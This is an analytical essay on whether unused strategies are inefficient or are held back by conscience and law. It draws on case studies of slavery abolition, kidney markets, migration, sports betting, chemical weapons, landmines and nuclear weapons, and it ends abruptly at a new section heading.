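Some situations in economic history can help distinguish unprofitable strategies from those that conscience or law suppresses. Britain gave up the slave trade while its rivals continued it. Iran allows people to sell a kidney, which other countries forbid. In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that had kept sports betting illegal in most states.

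### The British slave trade

The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in the colonies. The Atlantic slave trade was over by 1867. Anyone who inferred inefficiency from its absence would conclude that it had become unprofitable.

The historian Eric Williams argued something close to this in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). According to David Brion Davis's summary in The New York Review of Books, Williams thought the sugar colonies had been in irreversible decline since American independence, with exhausted soil, heavy debts and inefficient labor. Subsidies kept them going but led them to grow more sugar than the protected British market could absorb. Williams granted that the abolitionists ran a brilliant campaign, but held that overproduction made abolition necessary.

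Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, argued that Britain banned the slave trade against its own economic interests, when British slavery was at the height of its potential, because the public had mobilized against the trade. He used the same kind of trade statistics as Williams. Commerce between Britain and the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century, and the colonies' share of British trade did not begin its long decline until well after 1807, by which time the ban had cut off their supply of labor. If so, the decline was more a result of abolition than a cause of it.

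Comparing Britain with its rivals is a better test than the trend before 1807, because the rivals kept the practice that Britain banned. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), report that British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and that the share was rising. Over the 35 years after the ban, British West Indian production fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210%. A shortage of workers, rather than land, explains the difference, because Britain had plenty of uncultivated land in Trinidad and Guiana.

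Slaveholders under British rule also behaved as if owning people was still profitable. Martins (2026) reports in *Capital and Coercion* that households in the Cape Colony kept accumulating slaves for decades after the ban on imports had driven up prices. Martins attributes this more to the slaves' financial value as capital than to demand for their labor. The Cape is therefore weaker evidence about how productive slave labor was, since some of the slaves' value came from scarcity created by the ban.

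Kaufmann and Pape estimated Britain's losses by comparing its actual income with what it could have earned if it had kept the trade, then adding government spending. They give each item as a yearly average for 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal effort | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
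| The slave trade itself, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total as Kaufmann and Pape state it | 1.78% |

The items add up to 1.95%, which exceeds the stated total by exactly the 0.17% for exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape may have left that item out to avoid counting some sales twice. They also estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, most of them to disease.

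The historian Alan Lester objects that campaigners for a naval memorial present the total as the cost of the Royal Navy's West Africa Squadron, when only the first line relates to the patrols and most of the rest is business that Britain did not do. That is a fair complaint about the memorial campaign, but the shadow price of abolition does include forgone business. A bigger uncertainty is what the ships, sailors and money did instead. The more easily merchants found other profitable work, the smaller the real loss.

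Britain's losses do not prove that it acted from conscience, since it might have been trying to weaken its competitors or might have misjudged the cost. Kaufmann and Pape reject both explanations. By the late 1830s, when Britain began to press other countries hard, cutting off their supply of slaves mainly raised the price of sugar and coffee for British consumers. Almost no one stood to gain except the West Indian planters, who no longer had political influence. Opponents of abolition also publicized its costs at every stage. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. When Parliament voted £20 million in 1833 to compensate slaveholders, people expected it to raise taxes by 4% for ten years.

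More recent work on the patrols supports this. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarizes a paper by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. At their peak around 1850, the patrols occupied over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet, but they reduced the slave trade only modestly. Brazil's own law of 1850 reduced it far more. Several politicians tried to end the patrols because of the expense. Gwee and Tan analyzed the votes and found that ideology was the main reason members of Parliament supported the patrols.

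Still, the people whose conscience drove the movement were a minority. Kaufmann and Pape trace its core to Protestant groups outside the established Church, the largest of which made up about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s. Many of them thought that God would punish England for slavery and for corruption at home. They succeeded because the two main parties were so evenly matched that each needed their support. Lester infers from this that self-interest drove the policy. That was true of some party leaders, but opposing slavery could win them votes only because many voters cared about the issue.

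Britain's moral opposition to slavery also had limits. For eleven years, import duties made British consumers pay about £5 million a year extra for sugar grown by free workers. In 1846 Parliament equalized the duties, and Britain began buying cheap sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil. Lester adds that people the navy took off slave ships rarely went free in any ordinary sense. Officials forced many into the army or into unpaid apprenticeships of up to 14 years.

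Few historians now accept Williams's explanation of abolition, although his other arguments have regained influence. *Funhouse Mirror* (Brown, 2023) describes how scholars rejected the main claims of Williams's book in the 1970s and 1980s, and how a later generation returned to its questions about what slavery contributed to British wealth. Brown considers Williams's account of the abolitionists' motives simplistic, but accepts that some of their leaders stood to gain from abolition. One of them, James Cropper, had invested heavily in East Indian sugar, which competed with Caribbean sugar.

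There is strong evidence that the British slave trade was still profitable in 1807. There is also good evidence that moral objections led to its abolition, through party politics and then law, but it is less conclusive because the people who voted for abolition had mixed motives. The law was the binding constraint on slave merchants in Liverpool.

All these figures leave out the people who suffered most. Even with the patrols, traders shipped an average of 525,000 captives per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. If a voyage earns its owners 10 and does 100 worth of harm to the captives, the net result for owners and captives together is a loss of 90. Economic historians who conclude that slavery was profitable are claiming only that the owners gained.

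### Kidney sales

Unlike the sale of slaves, who never agreed to be sold, a kidney sale can have a willing seller and a willing buyer. Economists treat kidney sales as a standard case of repugnance because much of the opposition comes from third parties. *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) reports that every country except Iran forbids payment for kidneys.

Kidney sales are banned even though they would clearly be valuable to buyers. When Elias and colleagues wrote, about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney. They spent an average of four and a half years on dialysis, and several thousand a year died because they could not find a donor. Each transplant saves $150,000 to $200,000 in direct costs, mostly for the public insurer Medicare. If Medicare paid a donor $30,000, it would still save at least $120,000.

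Iran has had a legal market in kidneys since 1988. Sellers receive a fixed sum from the government and usually a further payment from the recipient. Iranian doctors reported that the waiting list had disappeared by 1999, but critics reply that many poor patients never got onto the list. Iran did not authorize transplants from brain-dead donors until 2000, so patients had few alternatives to buying, and another country might see less demand. Still, people took up the practice once it was legal and have continued it for decades.

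The evidence strongly suggests that patients elsewhere do not buy kidneys because of the law, but it does not settle whether the average seller would gain. Most Iranian sellers have been poor, and when the urologist Javaad Zargooshi surveyed several hundred of them around 2000, a large majority said they would not do it again. A person can sell a kidney to pay a debt and be in debt again a few years later, in worse health.

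The law exists because people object, and Elias and colleagues tried to find out what exactly they object to and whether saving more lives would change their minds. They surveyed 2,666 Americans in late 2017, in a sample that matched the population by sex, age, race and education. Each person read about the kidney shortage and then about one of eight possible systems for paying donors. The systems differed in three ways:

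- The payment was $30,000 or $100,000.
- It came in cash or in another form, such as tax credits or tuition vouchers.
- Either a public agency or the patient paid it.

Participants then chose between that system and the current one under five assumptions about how many transplants the new system would allow. These ranged from 19,000 a year, roughly the actual number at the time, to 38,000, enough to meet annual demand.

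On average, 57% supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70% did if it met all the demand. Each 10-point increase in transplants raised support by about 2.6 points. The size and form of the payment made no clear difference, but support was about 15 points lower when patients had to pay. Offsetting that drop would have taken an increase in transplants of almost 60 points. Participants worried most that patients with money would get kidneys ahead of those without.

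Individual responses varied widely around the averages. About 46% favored payment in all five scenarios, and 21% opposed it in all five. Another 18% opposed payment at first but changed their minds when the number of transplants was high enough. Most of the rest had no consistent pattern, and a few moved in the opposite direction. The consistent opponents acted as if they were under a prohibition, at least within the range the survey covered, while those who switched treated their objection as a penalty that a large enough benefit could outweigh. *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, an earlier experiment by Elias, Lacetera and Macis, found that the median participant would accept payment by a public agency if it raised the supply of kidneys by six percentage points, but would accept payment by patients only if it raised the supply by thirty.

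People can easily claim principles in a survey, so the researchers also put a little money at stake. They offered participants an extra $1 if they would let the researchers donate $1 to a foundation that wants to expand compensation for donors. Only 21% of the consistent opponents agreed, compared with 43% of the others. The opponents who refused gave up a dollar, which shows some sincerity but is weak evidence of what they would do if offered more.

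If these answers are reliable, most Americans would accept some form of payment that federal law has forbidden since 1984. The participants had just read a long description of the shortage, which may have made them more favorable to payment than voters in general. Even so, the survey suggests that a ban can persist when most people don't share the objection behind it. A determined minority and widespread dislike of one version of the trade may be enough to keep every version illegal.

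### Migration and the bills on the sidewalk

Moving to a richer country is one of the surest ways for a poor person to earn more, yet most people who would like to move do not. The US visa lottery for 2010 had 13.6 million entrants for about 50,000 places. Law is the binding constraint for most of those who lost.

In *Economics and Emigration: Trillion-Dollar Bills on the Sidewalk?* (2011), the economist Michael Clemens reviewed estimates of what the world loses by restricting migration. Four studies estimated that removing all barriers to migration would raise world output by between 67% and 147%. Most estimates of the gain from removing all remaining barriers to trade in goods were below 3%.

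Clemens used a rough calculation to show why the numbers are so large. He supposed that one billion people live in a rich region and earn $30,000 a year each, while six billion live in a poor region and earn $5,000. Migrants may be less productive than the people already in the rich region, so he assumed that the first to move would gain only 60% of the $25,000 gap, or $15,000. The gain shrinks as more people arrive, so he assumed an average of $7,500. If half of the poor region moved, three billion people would gain a total of $22.5 trillion a year. That would increase world income, initially $60 trillion, by about 38%, before counting any effects on people who do not move.

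The result depends heavily on how much of the income gap comes from places rather than people. A bus driver in a rich city earns far more than one in a poor city for much the same work, which suggests that place matters a lot. But if migrants gained only 20% of the gap at first, and the average gain was again half of that, the total would fall to $7.5 trillion, or 12.5%. The calculation also assumes that billions of people would move, and nobody has observed migration close to that scale.

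The main objection is that migrants could make the place they move to less productive. Rich countries are productive partly because of their institutions and habits, and the economist George Borjas has argued that very large numbers of newcomers might weaken them. In Clemens's example, the rich region's total income would be $67.5 trillion after the move, and a one-third fall in its productivity would erase the whole gain. Clemens and Lant Pritchett later tried to estimate the extent to which migrants bring low productivity with them and how quickly they adapt. They concluded that the most efficient policy would keep some restrictions but allow considerably more migration than countries do now. Countries therefore seem to be missing a real gain from opening their borders moderately, but the case for fully open borders remains uncertain.

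If the gain is real, why has nobody collected it? Clemens's title alludes to Mancur Olson's 1996 lecture *Big Bills Left on the Sidewalk*, which opens with an old joke about two economists. One sees a $100 bill on the ground and bends down to pick it up. The other makes the inefficiency inference and says not to bother, because if the bill were real, someone would have taken it already.

Olson thought the inference works for small gains, because if one person can take a gain and keep it, someone usually will. But he argued that whole countries forgo enormous gains. If every country already made the most of what it had, poor countries would be poor only because they lacked land, capital, skills or knowledge. Olson found that none of these could explain most of the gap. Much useful knowledge is available cheaply or for free. Workers who move from a poor country to a rich one earn several times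 as much almost at once, with the same skills. East and West Germany, and North and South Korea, began with similar people and cultures and ended with very different incomes. Olson concluded that the differences came mainly from institutions and policies.

No individual can adopt better institutions alone, and campaigning for a reform can be a bad deal for everyone who might bring it about, even when the reform would greatly benefit the country. Suppose a reform would be worth $1 billion to a country of 10 million people, or $100 each. A citizen who spends $1,000 campaigning for it loses $900 even if that spending secures the reform. The people who profit from the old rules are often few and well organized, so they have much more reason to spend money defending them.

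Migration faces an extra obstacle because most of the gain goes to people who cannot vote in the country that would have to admit them. Suppose a migrant would gain $7,500 a year and the residents would want $1,000 a year to agree. Both sides could benefit from a deal, but the migrant cannot offer one to millions of voters, and the voters have no reason to trust a promise that politicians will pass the money on. Many voters also care about things other than income, such as keeping their neighborhoods as they are, and to that extent they are not seeking this gain. There is therefore strong evidence that law is what constrains migrants. There is only moderate evidence that governments keep the law because of coordination problems and voters' other goals, since some voters may be right that very large flows would leave them worse off.

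Olson's argument applies less to someone who would receive a large share of the gain. A ruler or company that received a tenth of the gain from the $1 billion reform would collect $100 million and might well pay for the campaign, even if everyone else ignored it because their own shares were too small.

### Legal sports betting

From 1992 a federal law stopped most American states from authorizing sports betting, and only Nevada had a full legal market. In May 2018, in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not order states to keep sports betting illegal. By 2024, 38 states and Washington, DC, had legal betting. Nevada's bookmakers took nearly $5 billion in bets in 2017. According to the American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade group, legal bookmakers nationwide took about $93 billion in 2022 and about $150 billion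 in 2024.

Many Americans were already betting despite the ban, through illegal bookmakers or foreign websites. If they switched to legal companies, the legal figures would rise without anyone betting more. The rise is therefore not clear evidence that the ban had held back something people wanted.

Nobody knows how much illegal betting there was. In 1999 a federal commission reported estimates ranging from $80 billion to $380 billion a year, and before the ruling the Gaming Association often cited about $150 billion. In 2022 the association estimated that about $64 billion a year was still going to illegal operators. Legal betting had grown by about $88 billion since 2017. If illegal betting had started at $150 billion, it had fallen by $86 billion, which would account for nearly all of that growth. If it had started at $80 billion, it had fallen by only $16 billion, and the other $72 billion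 of growth was new betting. If it had started at $380 billion, total betting would have shrunk by more than half while companies were putting it on phones and advertising it during games, which is hard to believe. The association also had a reason to favor high estimates, because they made legalization look like a way to fight crime.

Household finances provide better evidence. *Gambling Away Stability* (2024), by Scott Baker, Justin Balthrop and colleagues, uses bank and card transactions to compare households in states that legalized online betting at different times. Betting spread quickly after legalization. Spending on other gambling did not fall, but households invested less, and those already short of money ran up more credit card debt. Transaction records can miss cash paid to a local bookmaker, so some of these people may have been betting before. But moving the same bets from a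 bookmaker to an app would not have left them with less money, so at least a substantial part of the betting was probably new.

Betting companies entered the market as soon as states let them, and in 2024 they kept nearly $14 billion of what customers bet. This is very strong evidence that law was the binding constraint on the companies, and good evidence that it had held back many bettors, though some of the growth in betting must be due to phones and advertising, which made betting much easier than it had been in 1992.

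The people who took up betting lost about nine cents of every dollar they bet in 2024. Some of them presumably got that much enjoyment out of it, as they might from a ticket to the game. Others wanted to make money and chose a poor way to do it. When people rush to do something after a ban ends, their rush shows that they wanted to do it, not that it was profitable for them. An optimizer that cared only about money would have to look at the returns, and it would rather own the betting company than be one of its customers. Betting can make money for the company and still be a loss for society, because the company's profit excludes the harm to customers who gamble away their savings and to the families who depend on them.

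## Evidence from warfare: chemical weapons, landmines and nuclear weapons

Betting companies obeyed the federal ban because the authorities could close them down. A government at war faces no such authority, and if it fears defeat, it has strong reasons to set its scruples aside. If its army still leaves a weapon unused, the obvious explanation is that the weapon would not help it win, but the army may also fear retaliation, or its generals may have misjudged what works.

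### Why the leading armies gave up gas

In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, Devereaux (2020) thinks gas is not effective, at least for the best armies. Devereaux learned at school that the nations of the world banned gas after World War I because they found it too horrible, but that explanation assumes gas is effective. The essay covers only lethal chemical weapons, not tear gas.

Devereaux argues that armies can do the same job better with conventional explosives than with gas. A gas mask costs less than a rifle, so a rich army can protect all its soldiers from gas, but no soldier can wear anything that stops a large bomb. The best armies also try to win by moving faster than their opponents can react, and gas hinders the attacker's own advance.

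Fighting at that speed takes expensive equipment, long training and junior officers who can make their own decisions. Some armies lack the money, and some rulers fear that independent officers would plan a coup. Armies that cannot fight this way fall back on trenches and sieges, often against opponents without masks, and gas has been more useful in those conditions. The two largest uses of gas since World War I fit this pattern. Iraq used it in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and the Assad government used it in the Syrian civil war, mostly against civilians.

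The behavior of leaders with few scruples also supports Devereaux's argument. Stalin did not use gas even when German troops were close to Moscow, and Devereaux doubts that conscience or fear of escalation would have stopped him from using a weapon that could win the war. The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the Cold War looking for a good way to use chemical weapons against each other, and apparently found none.

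Devereaux's other main evidence is the weapons that the same governments refuse to ban. The United States and Russia have stayed out of the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and both keep nuclear weapons. Yet both agreed to destroy their chemical weapons, and the United States finished doing so in 2023. If moral feeling were behind these decisions, it should have affected the other weapons too. Devereaux concludes that great powers ban only weapons they no longer need, and predicts that chemical warfare would "come screaming back" if chemical weapons ever became more effective than the alternatives.

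Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* by comparing the two world wars. In 1915 generals were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches and did not know how much gas would help. By 1918 they knew that it had hardly affected the outcome. It had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead. In World War II all the major powers had gas but barely used it on the battlefield. Treaties had placed similar restrictions on gas before both wars, so law alone cannot explain the difference. Better knowledge of how little gas helped can explain it, but the memory of the first war may also have made more people abhor gas.

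### Retaliation, taboo and military habit

Scharre and Lamberth give more weight to the fear of retaliation than Devereaux does. Japan used gas in China, which had no gas of its own. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust but made no significant use of it against armies that could retaliate with gas. Many countries ratified the 1925 protocol against gas with the reservation that it would stop binding them if an enemy used gas first.

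Armies may refrain from using gas because it works only against unprotected people, or because they fear retaliation. Both explanations predict that armies would use gas in China and Syria but not against Britain, because people who could not retaliate usually had no masks either. Evidence of this kind therefore does not show which explanation is right.

An attacker that nobody can hit back might want gas if states have avoided it mainly because they fear retaliation, but not if they have avoided it because it works worse than explosives. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan, so both governments apparently thought it could be worthwhile in some situations.

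The political scientist Richard Price argues that there is also a real taboo. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald accept that deterrence matters but argue that it does not by itself explain why states have left chemical and nuclear weapons unused. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price attributes the taboo more to history than to law. He says people grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never of civilians choking on gas, and each decade without gas made its use seem more abnormal.

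The odd boundaries of the taboo support Price's account. Scharre and Lamberth note that prohibitions on poison are ancient and appear in many cultures, although it is unclear why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war. A calculation of effectiveness alone seems unlikely to have produced these prohibitions.

Price (2013) also observed that both sides denied responsibility after the large chemical attack in Syria in 2013, and argued that the outcry had strengthened the taboo. The denials are good evidence that governments expect others to disapprove. They are weaker evidence that the taboo restrains anyone, since whoever carried out the attack broke the taboo and then lied about it.

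Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, explains restraint by the habits and beliefs that armed services develop about the right way to fight. He argues that the services press for weapons that fit those beliefs and neglect the rest. His *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* also lists public hostility to a weapon and leaders' fear of losing political support among the possible reasons for restraint.

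Britain and Germany entered World War II with limits on bombing cities, on submarine attacks against merchant ships and on gas. Only the limit on gas held. Britain's Royal Air Force was organized around long-range bombing, but no comparably powerful service was organized around gas. Hugh Trenchard, the RAF's chief between the wars, had claimed that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times its physical effect, apparently without evidence.

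*Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) attributes Germany's restraint to early victories with conventional weapons, a growing shortage of raw materials and, at least in the armed forces, fear of Allied retaliation. None of these is a moral objection, but the first two would not have made gas inefficient for every other country.

If Legro is right, armies may leave a weapon unused without having judged its usefulness well, as Go professionals did with the early corner invasion. They can also adopt a weapon for poor reasons. Supporters of bombing expected civilians to rise up and demand peace, which Scharre and Lamberth call wildly unrealistic. The weapons armies use are evidence of what they believe will work, and those beliefs are sometimes wrong.

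Critics object that Devereaux's case is mainly about battles, when gas was always partly a means of terrorizing civilians, who cannot move around and hide as soldiers do. Before World War II, many people expected gas attacks on cities. Devereaux notes that the British government gave civilians masks, and that masks protect people from gas far better than anything protects them from bombs. But the speed of modern armies is irrelevant to attacks on a city. Air forces spent years trying to break civilian morale without using gas, and fear of retaliation seems to explain why they didn't use it at least as well as inefficiency does.

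Another weakness in Devereaux's case is its reliance on the lack of investment in better chemical weapons by the leading military research programs. The essay presents this as a reassuring sign that researchers do not expect to find any, but it is partly a result of the treaty, which forbids such research. The Cold War is better evidence, since both superpowers were still free to look for a use and had plenty of time.

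### Tear gas in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine only partly tests both accounts, because most of the evidence concerns tear gas. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Russia and Ukraine have both joined the treaty.

In November 2024 the OPCW (2024), which oversees the treaty, reported that two laboratories working independently had found tear gas in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. A second inquiry, into three incidents in October 2024, found tear gas in all the grenades collected from dugouts but blamed neither side, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

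In November 2026 Ukraine released its own investigation, which concluded that Russian forces were responsible for a tear gas attack in September 2024. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes it as the first investigation to link the gas to Russia's military. Ukraine says there have been about 14,000 similar incidents, and soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of them. That would be about eight incidents a day since the full-scale invasion began.

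Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) reports that the laboratories identified the chemical, while Ukrainian investigators decided who had used it. The OPCW found that the investigators had handled the evidence in line with its standards, but it has not ruled on who was responsible for the many incidents Ukraine reports. Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian colonel as a suspect in a series of attacks in the same region, but no court has tried the case.

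Russia denies using banned munitions. Its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). He also told RIA Novosti (2026) that Russia regularly gives the OPCW data on Ukraine's use of toxic chemicals. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union nevertheless called on Russia to stop (Reuters, via Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 2026).

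The laboratory findings are strong evidence that someone used tear gas at the front. The evidence that Russia used it comes from Ukraine, its opponent in the war, although the OPCW's review of the procedures makes that evidence more credible. Ukraine also supplied the count of 14,000 cases, and the laboratories have examined only a few of them.

If Russian troops did use tear gas on this scale, their conduct fits Devereaux's reasoning, even though the essay excludes such agents. The front line has moved slowly for years, and Reuters reported Western intelligence findings that Russian forces used the gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches. The army apparently found a banned substance useful in these conditions and used it despite the treaty.

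Price could reply that Russia's denials and countercharges resemble those in Syria. A government that saw nothing wrong with tear gas in war could say so. But the Ukrainian investigators got their video of the attack from a pro-Russian channel. If the video is genuine, at least some of Russia's supporters saw no need to hide it. The taboo may work here mainly as a penalty that governments try to avoid through denial, and much less as a conviction that the soldiers share.

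Neither side has openly used lethal gas. In 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using a gas that armies also used in World War I, and the Kremlin called the accusation baseless. Devereaux would expect lethal gas to be of little use between armies that have masks, and Price would expect the taboo against it to be stronger than the one against tear gas. Its rarity therefore doesn't favor either explanation.

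### The states that left the landmine treaty

A campaign by nongovernmental organizations led to the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines. Mines stay in the ground after a war ends, and by the mid-1990s they had killed thousands of civilians and injured tens of thousands. According to Scharre and Lamberth, 164 countries had joined the treaty by 2022, and more than 53 million mines had been removed or destroyed. The inefficiency inference, applied to this record, would imply that mines are of little use to the armies that lay them.

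In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, and their governments said the danger of attack had grown. Lithuania also left the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which can leave unexploded bomblets behind for years. The other four had never joined that treaty. Ukraine, which Russia had already invaded, announced that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty.

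Devereaux had written five years earlier that signing such treaties is easy for countries that do not expect to fight, or that have an ally who will use the weapons for them. Few states that expect a conventional war sign them. Scharre and Lamberth noted in 2022 that Finland and Ukraine first raised the possibility of leaving the landmine treaty in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. Of the six NATO members that border Russia, all except Norway had decided to leave it by the end of 2025.

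A country with peaceful neighbors gives up almost nothing by banning mines, because it would not lay any anyway. Most of the treaty's 164 members were probably in that position, so the number of members was poor evidence about whether mines work. Countries near Russia came to have more to lose from the ban, and most of them decided that it was too much. Their objection to mines turned out to work like a penalty that a large enough benefit could outweigh. Norway, which kept the ban, may object to mines more firmly, or it may have felt less threatened.

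The withdrawals are also evidence against the claim that states give up only useless weapons. Finland joined the landmine treaty in 2012 and destroyed its mines, but later decided that it needed them. For some years the treaty kept Finland from holding mines it would otherwise have kept, but Finland withdrew once the threat became serious.

None of the five tried to leave the ban on chemical weapons, although they feared the same invasion. Devereaux would predict this, since governments that want every useful means of defense would presumably want gas if it were useful. This supports his view only moderately, because a stronger taboo and the prospect of losing allies' goodwill could also have kept them in the ban.

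### Nuclear weapons

States constantly rely on nuclear weapons to deter and threaten one another, but they have not detonated one in war since 1945. The question is therefore why they have not detonated them, and nobody thinks the reason is that the weapons are too weak.

Deterrence can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other. In Fearon's model, the enormous losses from a nuclear war would leave a wide range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. But the United States also did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or in the 1991 Gulf War, when its opponents had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo had developed by then. In her account, American leaders had come to see nuclear weapons as something a civilized country does not use, and they expected outrage at home and abroad if they used them.

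Other explanations do not require a taboo. Nuclear strikes might have achieved little in those wars, or they might have encouraged other countries to build and use nuclear weapons. Even a leader with no moral feeling could hold back for fear of setting that precedent.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether the American public has such a taboo. Participants read a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success. The conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, assigned at random to each participant.

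This experiment is close to the ideal test described earlier, because it changes how effective the forbidden option is while leaving the moral objection in place. About 19% of people preferred the nuclear strike when both strikes were equally likely to succeed, and just over half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Its effectiveness should hardly have mattered if people treated nuclear use as unthinkable.

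The gap suggests that about a third of the public would switch to the nuclear strike if it offered such an advantage. Nearly half would still choose a conventional strike that would probably fail. They may treat nuclear use as prohibited, or they may give it a penalty too large for this benefit to outweigh. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the aversion was weak and depended mainly on consequences. Opponents of nuclear use seemed to worry most that it would lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

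Later experiments have mostly supported this conclusion. The original analysis excluded participants who failed a question about the story, which can distort a comparison between randomly assigned groups. Peter Aronow, Jonathon Baron and Lauren Pinson repeated the experiment without excluding anyone and reported in 2019 that the effect was probably stronger than originally thought. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran related experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. They reported in 2022 that many people's opposition again weakened when nuclear weapons offered a military advantage.

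In a 2017 study, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran and choose between a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers and an attack on an Iranian city. About 56% preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 67% preferred a conventional attack that would kill the same number. The 11-point difference is a rough measure of the aversion to nuclear weapons as such, and it is fairly small. About 48% still preferred the nuclear attack when the number of civilian deaths rose to 2 million.

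These results are mostly indirect evidence about presidents, who would make the decision. If most voters would approve of using nuclear weapons, fear of public anger in the United States is a weaker constraint than Tannenwald's account suggests, at least in the situations the survey described. But a president may still have a personal moral objection, know far more than voters about the likely results, or worry about allies, whom the survey did not include.

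The survey also leaves out much of what makes the real decision difficult. Participants know how likely each strike is to succeed and that nobody will die because of their answer, whereas a real leader hears conflicting estimates and is responsible for the deaths if they are wrong. Public approval could also fall quickly once people saw pictures of the victims.

Crisis games are better evidence about leaders than surveys are, because the players can be officials or experts and have to deal with the consequences of their moves. Reid Pauly studied records of American Cold War games and found that players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even where survey participants might have accepted it. The games are also imaginary, but they suggest that restraint is stronger among people close to the decision than among the public. They do not fully separate moral restraint from prudence, since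 experienced officials have more reason than most people to fear escalation. Researchers have since run similar games with AI models as players.

The evidence therefore suggests that inefficiency alone doesn't explain why leaders have held back from using nuclear weapons, but much of their restraint probably comes from fear of retaliation and of setting a precedent. Those fears could also restrain a leader without a conscience, as long as the leader had something to lose.

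### How often restraint has held

Famous cases like those above can mislead. Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the treaty on cluster munitions, and judge whether each worked. They do not know the outcome of three. In the table, "held" includes attempts that they consider generally successful with some exceptions.

| Purpose of the restriction | Held | Held partly or for a time | Failed |
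|---|---|---|---|
| To prevent unnecessary suffering, alone or with other aims | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Only to reduce civilian casualties | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Other aims, such as limiting an arms race | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 11 | 6 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 24 held, or 59%. Scharre and Lamberth stress that arms control is rare, and the list leaves out all the weapons that nobody seriously tried to restrict, so this rate doesn't measure the share of effective weapons that conscience or law can keep armies from using. Governments probably try more often when they expect to succeed. Some agreements also required them to give up very little, such as the one that keeps weapons off the moon.

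The entries are not independent either. Of the ten successful restrictions meant to prevent unnecessary suffering, six concern poison, chemical weapons or biological weapons. If Devereaux is right that gas has little value for leading armies, that alone could explain several of the six.

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are the two successes whose only purpose was to protect civilians, though Scharre and Lamberth judged them successful before the withdrawals of 2025. The four failures include rules on submarine attacks and the bombing of cities. Bombers and submarines have caused far more suffering than most of the weapons states have successfully banned, so horror alone does not make a ban hold. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a ban. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but they are so effective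 that governments will not give them up.

Total bans are also easier to keep than partial ones because everyone can see when someone has broken them. The rules for bombers and submarines allowed attacks on some targets but not others, and each side could blame the other for going too far. A country may accept a limit on a useful weapon if it trusts its rivals to do the same, so a rule can fail because countries didn't coordinate, and not only because the weapon was valuable.

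Two cases suggest that states sometimes give up useful weapons. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held since 1995, although Scharre and Lamberth think that such lasers would have military value and that many armies could build them. However, the ban is easy to obey because armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Japan's shoguns effectively prohibited the production of firearms for about 250 years, even though firearms were effective weapons. The shoguns wanted to keep political control, and they could do without new firearms because no foreign army threatened them for most of that time.

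Nobody has counted how many useful weapons go unused because of restraint, so the numbers in this example are guesses. Suppose the earlier set of 100 useful and 100 useless strategies are weapons. If armies leave 98 of the useless ones unused, and restraint or ignorance keeps them from using 20 of the useful ones, the chance that an unused weapon is useful is 20 in 118, or 17%. That is much lower than the 48% under a strong taboo, so military non-use would be fairly good evidence of inefficiency. But if fear of retaliation keeps armies from using another 30 useful weapons, the chance rises to 50 in 148, or 34%, and an attacker that did not fear retaliation would have reason to reconsider those 30.

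## Evidence from bioprospecting

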